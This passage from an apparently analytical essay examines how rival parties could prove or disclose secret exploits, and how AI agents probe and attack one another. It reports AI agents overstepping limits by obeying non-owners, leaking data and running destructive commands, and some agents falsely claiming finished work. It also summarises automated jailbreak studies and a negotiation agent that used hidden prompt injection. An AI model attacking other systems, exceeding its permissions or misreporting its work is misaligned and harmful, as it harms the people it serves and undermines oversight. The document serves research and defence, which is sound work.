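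### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes such statements for computer programs as claims that running a particular program on a particular input produced a particular output. A proof system is sound if nobody can produce a valid proof of a false statement. To prove an exploit, A uses the target's software as the program and keeps the input, which is the attack, secret. The output shows that the software failed. Unlike an unopened hash, the proof immediately shows B that the exploit works.

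*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) proved that three real software flaws existed without revealing the inputs that trigger them. All three flaws were already public and patched. The tool simulates the target program on a simple virtual processor and raises a flag if the program does something forbidden, such as writing outside its own memory. The prover shows that some secret input raises the flag.

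| Program | Steps simulated | Time to run the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRIT (converts images) | 5,000 | 4 minutes | 0.8 GB |
| FFmpeg (plays and converts video) | 79,000 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL (encrypts web traffic) | 1.3 million | 36 hours 45 minutes | 460 GB |

The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which lets an attacker read other users' secrets by sending a short "heartbeat" message with a false length. The proof showed that OpenSSL leaked private data without revealing that heartbeat messages were involved. It also revealed the kind of flaw, a limit on the number of steps, and something about the types of instruction involved. Those details could greatly help a defender with good search tools find the flaw.

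Proofs like these could also help with bug bounties for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that often hold money. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how someone who finds a bug could prove that a secret series of transactions would drain a contract, while publishing only short fingerprints of the blockchain's state before and after. If they revealed the transactions, someone else might use them first.

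A large enough quantum computer could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin, and researchers at Google and elsewhere found a way to do one of the main steps with far fewer computing resources. In March 2026, they kept the method secret but published zero-knowledge proofs, which let outsiders check the claim without seeing the circuits, or sequences of quantum operations. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) states that they have a circuit that needs at most 1,175 quantum bits and gives the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. The researchers published a hash that identifies the circuit and derived the test inputs from it, so they couldn't choose tests to suit a faulty circuit. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that unsupported claims about such attacks can also damage confidence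 in a currency.

B can check a proof like this without trusting A's word, but it has to trust the software that does the checking. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm found bugs in Google's program and used them to forge a proof that passed verification, for a circuit that needed impossibly few resources. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific result still stands. Forgery is a particular risk in a dispute over an exploit, because the party offering the proof is likely to be good at finding bugs in software.

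Google's secret lasted about two months, until *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented circuits that need about 1.5% more quantum bits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Gidney, who had found the original improvement, congratulated Schrottenloher in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). Gidney hadn't expected the secret to last the year.

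Gidney thinks that announcing a hidden solution draws people to the problem, and that just knowing a solution exists can help them find it. One public challenge to improve such circuits came directly from the Google paper, and *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition on the same task. Gidney also warns that criminals can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the secret. He now thinks researchers should publish openly, because the benefits of such proofs are negligible.

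A proof probably helps a rival less than this case suggests. Gidney's team had already published the key multiplication technique in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, and Schrottenloher had read it. The target of an exploit usually won't have such a good hint.

### Proofs about neural networks

None of these hashes and proofs concerns a weakness in a neural network. Publishing a hash of such an exploit would be easy, since a jailbreak or a record of a Go game is just a file, but a zero-knowledge proof would be much harder. The virtual processor that Cuéllar and colleagues built has to break floating-point arithmetic, which neural networks use constantly, into many simpler steps. The proof would also have to cover far more computation. If KataGo makes 100 moves in a game and examines 4,096 positions for each, its network may run about 400,000 times.

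A single win wouldn't prove much either, because A could play a thousand games and submit the luckiest. B needs to know A's win rate. Google's method of choosing tests could help. A would publish a hash of its adversary, and that hash would determine all the random choices in, say, a hundred games. The proof would then cover A's win rate in those games.

Jailbreaks raise two further problems. A Go game has a score, but somebody has to decide whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous. If the two sides use an AI judge, A may have found a way to fool the judge instead of the chatbot. A also can't simulate a hosted model without its weights, so A would need the developer's help to prove anything about that model this way.

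### A trusted third party

A could instead demonstrate its exploit to a referee that both sides trust. The referee runs B's system on its own computers, lets A attack it and tells B only the score. This works for a hosted model if B gives the referee access, and it directly measures the exploit's odds of success.

Anthropic already pays six security firms to check some of the flaws its models find. The firms try to reproduce each flaw before the software's maintainers hear of it, and by November they had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they had reviewed. So about one finding in 17 was wrong, even from a finder with a strong record. Anthropic reports many other flaws directly to maintainers, without this check. The checks are meant to spare maintainers from false reports, not to keep the flaws secret from them, so the maintainers get the full details afterwards.

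The referee learns everything and could leak or use the exploit. B may also distrust a referee that A has hired. Many governments would like to have the exploit themselves, so a government may be a poor referee even for a large dispute, where it might seem a natural choice.

### Sealed hardware

Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't normally read. In a process called *remote attestation*, the processor can also send outsiders a signed statement identifying the exact program running inside. A could load its exploit into the sealed area and B could load its system. A program that both sides had inspected would then run the attack a hundred times, report the success rate and delete everything else.

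*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes sealed hardware as an answer to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. In one of the paper's examples, an American agent wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB won't pay until it has checked the list, and the agent expects no payment after the check.

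The sale could go ahead if the buyer could promise to forget the list if it didn't buy. A person can't keep that promise, but an AI agent in sealed hardware could read the list and decide what it was worth. If the buyer then declined, the hardware would delete the agent and everything it had learned. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which sealing slowed a recent generation of Nvidia's AI chips by no more than 7%, so the method is practical for large models.

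Even a score alone can leak information if B can get many scores. B could submit a hundred slightly different versions of its system and see which ones the exploit failed against, much as an attacker probes a safety classifier that shows when it has blocked something. The sealed program should therefore allow only one test, or very few. Schlegel and Sun describe *one-time programs*, which run once and then destroy their secrets. People can already build these with sealed hardware.

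Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that the seal holds. Researchers have extracted secrets from sealed areas by observing how long operations take and which parts of memory they use, so A takes a considerable risk if the computer belongs to B.

### How much a proof costs its holder

Suppose one of these methods works perfectly, and B learns only that A has an exploit and would win 80% of the time. B can still search for the weakness. Let r be the chance that B finds and patches it before the two sides settle.

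The prize is still worth 100 and a fight still costs each side 10. If the sides split the saving from peace evenly, A gets 80 when the exploit survives and 50 when B has patched it. A therefore expects

80(1 − r) + 50r = 80 − 30r.

If A stays silent and B's low offer leads to a fight, A expects 70. Proving that the exploit exists is worthwhile only if 80 − 30r is at least 70, so r can be at most one third.

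| Chance that B finds and patches the flaw (r) | A expects from proving | B expects after the proof |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 74 | 26 |
| 1/3 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 35 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |

B expects only 10 from a fight, so it gains from the proof at any value of r. But when r is above one third, A keeps quiet, and they fight and waste 20 points between them.

The value of r depends partly on how long B has to search. A can keep r low by demanding a settlement within hours, but only if B can't reopen the deal later. The value also depends on how much the proof adds to what B already assumed. A company that believes its software is sound may start a serious search when it sees a proof, and AI tools now find flaws that people missed for decades. AI developers already expect universal jailbreaks and search for them, so r may be lower for a jailbreak than for an ordinary software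 flaw.

### Conditional disclosure

Sometimes A can't reveal the odds without also revealing the secret. *Conditional disclosure* means revealing private information only if the other side makes a binding commitment about how it will use that information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) works out what rational agents could achieve if they could make such commitments.

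In the paper's main example, two countries dispute some territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong, so it may offer too little and start a war with a strong opponent. A strong country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without an inspection, country 1 thinks the two places are equally likely, and it attacks neither because it would lose more by attacking the wrong one than it would gain by attacking the right one. After an inspection, it would know where to strike. Even a strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, so country 1 can't conclude from the refusal that country 2 is weak, as the usual argument says it could.

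DiGiovanni and Clifton then let each player submit a *commitment device*, a set of instructions that can take account of the other players' devices. It decides two things:

- whether to reveal the player's private information to each of the others;
- what the player will do in the dispute.

Country 2's device might reveal everything to country 1 if country 1's device will make a fair offer and leave the weak point alone. If country 1 submits any other device, country 2's device reveals nothing and punishes country 1, for example by going to war. Country 1 can't learn the secret before choosing a policy, because its device has already fixed the policy.

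The main result is that the players can reach any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. These include efficient outcomes, where no player could do better without another doing worse. In the example with A and B, A's device would reveal the exploit only to a device bound to give A 80 points and not to use what it learned to write a patch. A would get 80 and B 20, as if r were zero.

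This needs strong assumptions. Each player must be able to prove that what it reveals is true, and must be bound by its device once the others have read it. The players must also agree on how likely the various secrets were at the start and share a source of random numbers. Even then, the result shows only that an efficient outcome is possible. If A's device is set to demand at least 85 and B's to give at most 75, the players may fight even though both would have accepted 80. DiGiovanni and Clifton call the framework an idealised standard and say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions meet it.

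They also show how ordinary programs could play the part of the devices. Each program runs the other to see whether it would cooperate. But A's program would then run B's, which would run A's, and so on forever. To stop this, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε at every level, and shared random numbers make the programs do so at the same time. This creates a small opening for cheats, who can gain at most

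u[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1],

where u is the largest payoff anyone can get. If u is 100 and ε is 1%, a cheat gains no more than about 2 points.

Revealing a program's code to a rival may also reveal its secrets. One solution is to keep the secrets in a separate module. Another is for the agents to inspect copies of one another, an idea that also appears in the essays by Clifton and colleagues. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine a sealed box in which the copies read each other's full code and report only permitted information. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

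### Whether the copy is genuine

B could put a harmless copy in the box while the real B, which has made no promises, stays outside. B could also keep other copies offline and start them after the deal. Even careful inspection of the copy in the box doesn't rule out either possibility.

The best way to verify the copy is to check the machine that the agent actually runs on. If B's working system is in sealed hardware, A can compare that system's hash with the copy's. A neutral company that hosts both agents could also make this comparison and keep a record of changes. Neither method would reveal a second system that B has hidden elsewhere. Very capable AIs might find better ways both to verify copies and to fake them.

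Even a genuine copy may be impossible to understand. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that schemes of this kind can require agents to reveal their source code, which may be impractical. With a neural network, the learned numbers are a bigger difficulty than the code, because the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls these numbers incomprehensible to other agents. DiGiovanni and Clifton also doubt that separately trained agents could read each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

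Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by having each agent write its strategy as readable code, which a language model interprets for the other side. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a small simulated world where agents gather food together. The approach is promising, but A would still need proof that B follows the code it has shown.

### Whether B will keep its promise not to search

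After A's proof, B gains an average of 30r points by searching for the exploit, so it has an incentive to break a promise not to search. A would find it hard to catch B, since searching for the exploit looks much like routine security work. B is also worse off because it can't make a believable promise. If r is above one third, A keeps quiet and B gets 10 from a fight instead of the 20 it could have had from a deal.

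B could make a promise that A can check. For example, if B's system runs in sealed hardware, B could agree not to change the software until the deal ends, and A could check this because any patch would change the software's hash. But this would leave B's customers exposed to a flaw that B knew about, without their consent. Many companies couldn't legally or decently accept such a term.

Paying for the proof seems better. Suppose r is 0.5 and B deposits 15 points with an escrow agent, who will release them to A when it receives a valid proof. B can then search as much as it likes. A expects 65 + 15 = 80 and B expects 35 − 15 = 20, the same as if B had made an unbreakable promise not to search. In general, a payment of 30r has this effect. The two sides may still be able to make a deal if they disagree about r, because when r is 0.5, any payment between 5 and 25 leaves both no worse off than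 fighting.

A payment is much easier to confirm than the absence of a search, and a bluffer can't collect the money because it has no proof to offer. But regular payments would encourage people to develop exploits to sell proofs of them. A company that pays for private reports through a bug bounty accepts a similar risk, but its sellers don't threaten to attack.

### Whether anyone can unlearn a secret

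B's engineers can't forget how an exploit works once they have seen it, and they may not notice when that knowledge influences their later work. With human inspectors, a promise to use the information only for evaluation is therefore very hard to enforce, and whether conditional disclosure works depends on what B can do with the information.

Deleting the only copy of a software agent also deletes what it learned, which can't be done with a person. But Schlegel and Sun point out that an agent could keep a hidden copy unless the technology prevents it, so the reliability of the deletion depends on how well the hardware is sealed.

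The answer that leaves the box is also information, and B can't safely forget it because B needs it to decide what to offer. So r never quite reaches zero, but A can reduce r by agreeing to a less informative report. In the example, B doesn't need to know the exact success rate or the kind of weakness. If A wins either half the time or 80% of the time, one yes or no is enough to tell B which.

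## What follows for AI agents that probe one another

In most of the cases so far, people chose the target, started the search for an exploit and decided what to do with it. AI agents, models that plan and act over many steps with little supervision, could do all of this themselves and could target other agents. This could change how quickly exploits appear, how long they last and how well each side can judge its chances in a conflict. Researchers have measured some of these changes in small experiments, but claims about how they would affect bargaining are mostly extrapolation.

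### Models that attack other models

Lohn points out that repeated failure discourages human attackers, whereas an AI attacker can keep trying day and night until it finds a gap. He also gives the strongest reply, which is that each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to spot the attacker, disrupt its equipment and warn others.

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested how well models can attack other models without help. They told four reasoning models, which plan in notes hidden from the target, to jailbreak nine widely used models. Each attacker had one ten-turn conversation with each target about each of 70 harmful requests, for a total of 2,520 conversations. AI judges then rated the targets' answers for harm.

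The study's headline success rate is 97.14%, which means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings produced an answer with the highest harm rating. It isn't the chance that a given attack works. Even on cybercrime, where the attackers did best, only 7.89% of the targets' replies got the highest rating. But the conversations clearly made a difference, because when the researchers made the same requests directly, the most compliant target gave such an answer to only three of them.

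| Model | Role | Requests with at least one full success (out of 70) |
|---|---|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 63 |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 50 |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 63 |
| GPT-4o | Target | 43 |
| o4-mini | Target | 24 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2 |

Qwen3 did badly largely because it often explained its strategy or listed the questions it was going to ask, and the target then refused. Sometimes it lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped asking after a success, in some cases because its own safety training made it refuse to go on.

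All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer targets resist this sort of persuasion better, as Franco's tests of Claude Fable 5 showed, but attackers have improved too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how the two trends interact. They retrained 22 models to stop refusing to attack, and tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The attackers used four published jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each.

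An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For any one target, the success rate p roughly followed

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b · gap

where the gap is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the target's, after the same logarithmic transformation, and a and b are constants fitted to that target. This gives an S-shaped curve. Attacks usually work while the attacker is the more capable model, and success falls off quickly once the target is ahead. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues take as a sign that heavy safety training can protect a model for longer.

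This evidence suggests that a weak agent would rarely threaten a strong one, yet the Go adversaries beat a superhuman program despite being terrible players. Panfilov's attackers improvised with general methods and had 25 tries, while the Go adversaries trained for a long time against one frozen opponent. The curve is probably a good guide to improvised attacks but a poor one to attacks trained at length against a single target.

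### Agents that meet hostile messages

An agent can also use an exploit to get a better deal without threatening an attack. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. An early account covers about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan reports more than 180,000 for the published version.

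The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection. Its messages contained hidden commands that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. When the other agent then offered the attacker worse terms than it had revealed it would accept, the attacker asked, "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from a popular negotiation method.

The other agents gave the agent that used the exploit ratings in the bottom 4% of the field, and these counted towards the overall result. The agent with the best combined score prepared carefully before each negotiation and had safeguards to keep its plans from the other side. It reached a deal 81% of the time and was in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. So the exploit was profitable, but an agent could do nearly as well without it.

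This kind of exploit reveals the target's private information to the attacker. In the bargaining example, B risked a fight because it didn't know how much A would accept. If B could read A's limit, it would offer exactly that and avoid the fight, but A would get none of the resulting saving. Widespread prompt injection might make some bargains more peaceful but less fair. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in the contest could start a fight.

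Secrecy also mattered less than usual in the contest. Each negotiation was independent, so a victim couldn't learn from the last encounter or warn anyone. Because all the agents used the same model, a contestant could practise an injection on the model it would face.

Outside such contests, a better agent seems to bring a modest advantage. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail price negotiations than if the agents had been equally capable. An agent's own mistakes can cost much more. One agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its buyer had hoped to spend $500.

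Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested agents that could do more damage. They set up six agents with email accounts, long-term memory, a shared chat server and the power to run commands on their own virtual machines. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break them.

The researchers describe eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. One agent disabled its entire email program to protect a secret but didn't check that it had deleted the secret. The agents also resisted some attacks, including an attempt to inject instructions through a broadcast message.

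These results show that such failures happen but not how often, because the researchers were free to look for whatever worked. The attackers were people, and the agents themselves showed little initiative. The agents could schedule their own work, but they hardly ever did so without explicit instructions and usually asked their owners what to do next. This may be partly because the scheduling software was unreliable at the time. Claude Mythos Preview's discovery of thousands of serious flaws in ordinary software is better evidence of persistent machine search.

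### Faster repair

An agent that can patch itself within minutes is hard to threaten with an exploit. But fast patching also shortens the time an exploit stays usable, which gives its holder a reason to use it early.

Lohn sees an opposite effect. If AI makes new exploits easy to find, an attacker can expect to find one when needed, so it has less reason to act before its current exploit stops working. This could matter a good deal in a crisis. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100 a year for two years, A had such a reason because it expected 150 from fighting at once but at most 140 from waiting, since B would have a patch by the second year.

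Now suppose that A could build a new exploit in the second year at a cost of k. It could then fight for 70 − k, so B has to offer that much to keep the peace. The most A can get by waiting is

100 + 70 − k = 170 − k,

which is at least 150 if k is 20 or less. A peaceful deal is then possible. A doesn't have to build the second exploit, as long as B believes that it could. Cheap replacement therefore gives a holder less reason to rush, as well as less reason to hoard.

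It is unknown whether AI speeds up repair more than replacement. In the Go experiments, repair took far fewer resources than replacement once the defender had a copy of the attack. But a patch must also be installed, and Lohn notes that in ordinary software this usually takes much longer than developing the patch, because an update can cause an outage or interfere with other systems. An agent that changed itself every hour could become unreliable for the people and programs that depend on it. Its owner might reasonably forbid such changes, and the agent would then repair itself more slowly than it otherwise could.

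### Whether attack and defence settle down

If two agents keep attacking each other and repairing their weaknesses, they could eventually become robust, or they could make no lasting progress because each new defence reopens an old gap. Most of the evidence comes from game-playing programs.

AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top human league in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained against opponents designed to find its weaknesses. DeepMind called these opponents exploiters. Some attacked only the current main agents, while others attacked the whole pool of past and present players. The developers periodically reset the exploiters so that they would look for new attacks. The main agents also kept playing against old opponents so that they wouldn't lose the ability to beat them.

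The finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players. But attacks on KataGo showed that a high-ranking agent can still lose to a new exploiter trained against a frozen copy of it.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar contest between programs written by a language model. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors share a simulated computer and try to crash each other. Warriors can overwrite each other's instructions and their own. At each step, the surviving warriors split a fixed amount of credit, so a warrior scores well by surviving and eliminating others.

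In the first experiment, the language model repeatedly altered warriors to beat one human-written opponent, keeping the versions that did best. The researchers did this for each of 294 opponents. Together, the resulting specialists could beat or tie 96.3% of the human warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%. Like the Go adversaries, they were much better against their intended victims than against opponents in general.

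The second experiment added an arms race, in which the model developed a new warrior each round to beat the champions of earlier rounds. The researchers repeated this from 96 starting warriors, then tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors not used in training. Later champions did better on average than earlier ones, and one of the best beat 80% of the human-written warriors outright.

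The researchers also counted cycles, in which warrior a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Training each new warrior against all the earlier champions produced 77% fewer cycles than training it only against the latest one. Training against old opponents seems to keep such a contest from cycling, and Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work on StarCraft II that found the same.

Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as varied. The effect was weak, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. On their fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Change within each run also slowed, partly because the method made each new opponent a smaller share of the opposition.

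The human-written warriors in the test weren't designed to beat the evolved ones, so the experiment doesn't show that a late champion could withstand a warrior built specifically to beat it. Tseng and colleagues ran that kind of test in Go. New attackers still beat a program trained against nine rounds of earlier attacks, though mostly when the program did little search before each move. Agents that keep a record of past attacks will probably stop losing to them, but the evidence gives much less reason to expect that new attacks will run out.

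Real agents may also behave less predictably than either experiment suggests. In the Core War experiment, the old champions stayed fixed while the new one trained, but Kumar and colleagues point out that real attackers and defenders all adapt at the same time.

### Weaknesses that the attacker shares

Many agents will use the same few models, or models with similar training, so an agent that attacks another may reveal an exploit that its victim can use against it.

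An exploit that works on one AI system can work on others. The cyclic attack beat several Go programs, and one encryption trick worked on chatbots from two companies. Hammond and colleagues count many similar agents failing together among the main risks of agent networks. A good attacker can also be a vulnerable target. In Hagendorff's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded as an attacker on 50 of the 70 requests, and attackers succeeded against it on the same number.

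Fear of retaliation should make a holder more cautious. Let L be the average loss from somebody turning the exploit back on its user. Axelrod and Iliev's rule then becomes

s ≥ L + w(P − S)V.

If L is 0.2, the threshold in the worked example rises from 0.34 to about 0.45, and the value of the exploit falls from 0.77 to 0.55. So a shared weakness could deter attacks, much as fear that it would be copied kept Window unused for more than a year.

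However, an agent that suspects it shares a weakness with its rival can privately test the exploit on a copy of itself and repair the flaw before attacking, which reduces L to nearly zero. Attacking copies of itself also makes it easier to find its rival's weaknesses. Shared weaknesses would mainly restrain an agent that can't repair its own model, for example because it rents the model from a company. If it reported the flaw to that company, its rival would probably get the patch too.

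It is also uncertain how alike agents will be. Lohn expects that a few AI systems writing most of the world's software could spread the same flaws everywhere, but he notes that developers can tell a model to vary its work, and that people already share a lot of code. Two agents with the same model may also have different instructions, tools and filters, so an injection that works on one may fail against the other.

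### Agents that don't know their own weaknesses

So far, only the holder of an exploit has known its chances of success. With AI agents, both sides may misjudge their chances. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% just before it lost its ring of stones, and an agent in a dispute could be just as confident with as little reason.

There is little direct evidence on how well AI agents judge their own security. Shapira and colleagues report that their agents could not reliably recognise when an ordinary task was beyond them, and that several claimed to have finished jobs they hadn't. It is reasonable to guess that the same agents would also judge their own security badly, but the experiment didn't measure that.

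Ignorance alone doesn't cause a fight. If both sides believe that A would win 60% of the time, they can settle on those terms even if the true figure is 80%. Trouble starts when they disagree by more than the cost of fighting. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 10 each from a fight, an A that believes its chance is x won't accept less than 100x − 10. A B that puts A's chance at y won't give up more than 100y + 10. They can make a deal only if

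x − y ≤ 0.2.

If A thinks it would win 65% of the time and B thinks A would win 50%, they can still agree on anything between 55 and 60. If A's estimate is 75%, they can't agree unless one side's behaviour changes the other's mind. It therefore matters whether agents make the same mistakes. Two copies of one model might share a false confidence about their software and still agree on the odds, but each might also overrate its own side.

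*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes one way for two sides to avoid fighting over something they can't divide. If both trust a simulator of the fight, they can let a single run decide who gets the prize. Each side then has the same chance of winning as in a real fight, without the damage.

This can work even if neither agent understands its own weaknesses, provided the simulator runs the real systems. The simulator must also include A's exploit, or it will underestimate A's chances and A will prefer to fight. But including the exploit may let B learn how it works, which is the problem sealed hardware is meant to solve.

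### Estimating strength without seeing the exploit

Secret exploits may well cause fewer conflicts than the theory suggests. To make a fair offer, B needs to know only A's odds, which it may be able to estimate from A's general ability. Lohn observes that governments and companies already do something similar. They don't know a rival's particular tools, but they estimate how many skilled teams it has and assume that a good enough team can eventually get into any system.

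AI could make these estimates better. If attackers rely on widely available models, a defender can run the same models against its own systems to see how often they get in. People can also track AI's general ability without knowing any specific exploit. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that AI's abilities in cybersecurity double every eight months. In Core War, Kumar and colleagues used a warrior's code alone to predict how many human-written programs it would beat or tie with, and their prediction accounted for about 46% of the variation.

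A small calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose A can try 20 independent ways into B's system and each has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

B can work this out without knowing which one will succeed. If A secretly has an exploit that always works, B's estimate is only 12 percentage points too low, and a deal is still possible under the earlier limit of 20 points. But if A has time for only three attempts, B puts its chance at 27%. A secret exploit would then make that estimate wrong by 73 points. So general estimates are most useful when attackers are so strong that one more secret hardly matters. (The attempts also have to be independent, which is doubtful if one model thinks of all of them.)

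Lohn cautions that an attacker may have data, tools or expertise that the defender's tests lack, or may lack something the tests assume. The most capable models may also not be available to both sides. If the tests don't clearly show whether a system is safe, he thinks a capability may still bring an advantage only when it is used.

Go is the clearest example of why an AI system's general ability is a poor guide to its vulnerability. KataGo's owner could have estimated the danger much better by training an adversary than by comparing playing strengths. Testing with specialised attackers therefore seems essential, though it takes far more resources than looking up a benchmark score.

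The cost may be justified for a large company or a government. Lohn's argument probably holds for well-tested systems that face attackers with ordinary tools. It is weakest for new agents, whose owners have had little time to test them.

### Why early agents may have no safe way to disclose

Very advanced agents might avoid these problems by opening themselves to inspection and making binding promises. Clifton and colleagues give two reasons why the first capable agents may be unable to do this. First, if several powerful AI systems are developing quickly and competing, adopting the tools that would let them cooperate may be risky. Second, credible commitment and disclosure may require computations that no agent can carry out.

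An agent that lets a rival inspect it through a new and untested channel may lose its secrets, including any exploits it holds, if the channel leaks. Its developer may also fall behind while building something safer. Developers might settle on designs that make later inspection difficult, and Clifton asks whether engineers have to address this early for AI systems to be transparent to one another at all.

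Agents may also hurry to make threats before anyone can make promises. Clifton compares this to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. In his version, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, but both lose 10 if they crash. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. An agent with a fragile exploit is similarly tempted to commit to attacking unless its rival gives way, because the threat will be worth less later.

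More openness could help or hurt here. Clifton notes that a closely watched state is more likely to be caught preparing such a commitment, but that a commitment is also more useful when the other side can see it.

One reply is that early agents will mostly work for companies and governments, which have contracts, courts and diplomats. Lohn expects people to stay involved in strategic decisions even if AI becomes extremely capable, which would slow the pace. But he also expects owners to leave some tactical decisions to agents for speed, even where the agents aren't good at making them. An agent with that freedom could use up or reveal an exploit before its owner had considered a deal.

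Nobody has tested any of this. The argument rests on theory and comparisons with states. The danger would be greater if people gave agents the authority to start conflicts before disclosure tools matured.

### Reporting flaws and limiting attacks

Shared reporting of flaws is an obvious remedy when many agents use one model, since a single report can protect all of them. Suppose ten other agents search the same model, and each has a 5% chance per period of finding and reporting the holder's exploit. Its chance of surviving unused falls from 0.8 to

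0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.48.

Shared reporting encourages early use of an exploit, as does anything else that speeds up repair. In the worked example, it lowers the threshold for using the exploit from 0.34 to 0.11, but the exploit's value falls only from 0.77 to 0.69.

The scheme works better if agents also report the attacks they see. Lohn notes that defenders can already share what they learn from failed attacks. If shared warnings made every exploit stop working after one use, an exploit's value in the example would fall to about 0.53 and the threshold would go back up to 0.23. These figures illustrate the direction of the effects, which nobody has measured for agents.

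Reports are also a target for attackers, because a list of unpatched flaws in a popular model would be extremely useful to them. Whoever receives the reports therefore needs good security and the ability to patch the model quickly, but no one can patch every copy of an open-weight model.

Limits on probing would directly reduce the supply of exploits. Lohn suggests that if attackers have to run their models on a company's computers, the company can watch for attacks, restrict them and keep records for investigators. Rival countries might agree to deny such services to terrorists even if they agreed on little else. Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to train models not to jailbreak other models, and Panfilov and colleagues want developers to measure how well a model can do this before releasing it.

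Such limits are easy to remove when people can download the model. Panfilov and colleagues trained the refusals out of their attacker models with fewer than 1,500 examples. Defenders also need to probe systems to find flaws, so a strict ban would do the most harm to those who obeyed it. A more workable rule would let agents test their own systems but require the owner's permission to test any others. Enforcing it would require knowing who each agent belongs to. Shapira and colleagues mention that in February 2026 NIST began work on agent standards that prioritise identity, authorisation and security.

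Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents in groups, because developers mostly test them alone. One model is league training, in which some agents are rewarded only for finding weaknesses in the others. The Go results suggest that testers should keep training new attackers, and that passing once is only weak evidence that an agent is secure.

They also list limiting agents' power to make commitments and keeping people involved in decisions. Both would make it harder for an agent to bind itself to a threat. But conditional disclosure also depends on binding commitments, so a general limit would block some of the deals that could prevent a fight. Clifton points out that the law already lets people sign enforceable contracts but typically doesn't let them arrange to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. Under a similar rule for agents, a promise to pay for a proof or keep a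 secret would be enforceable, but a promise to attack would not.
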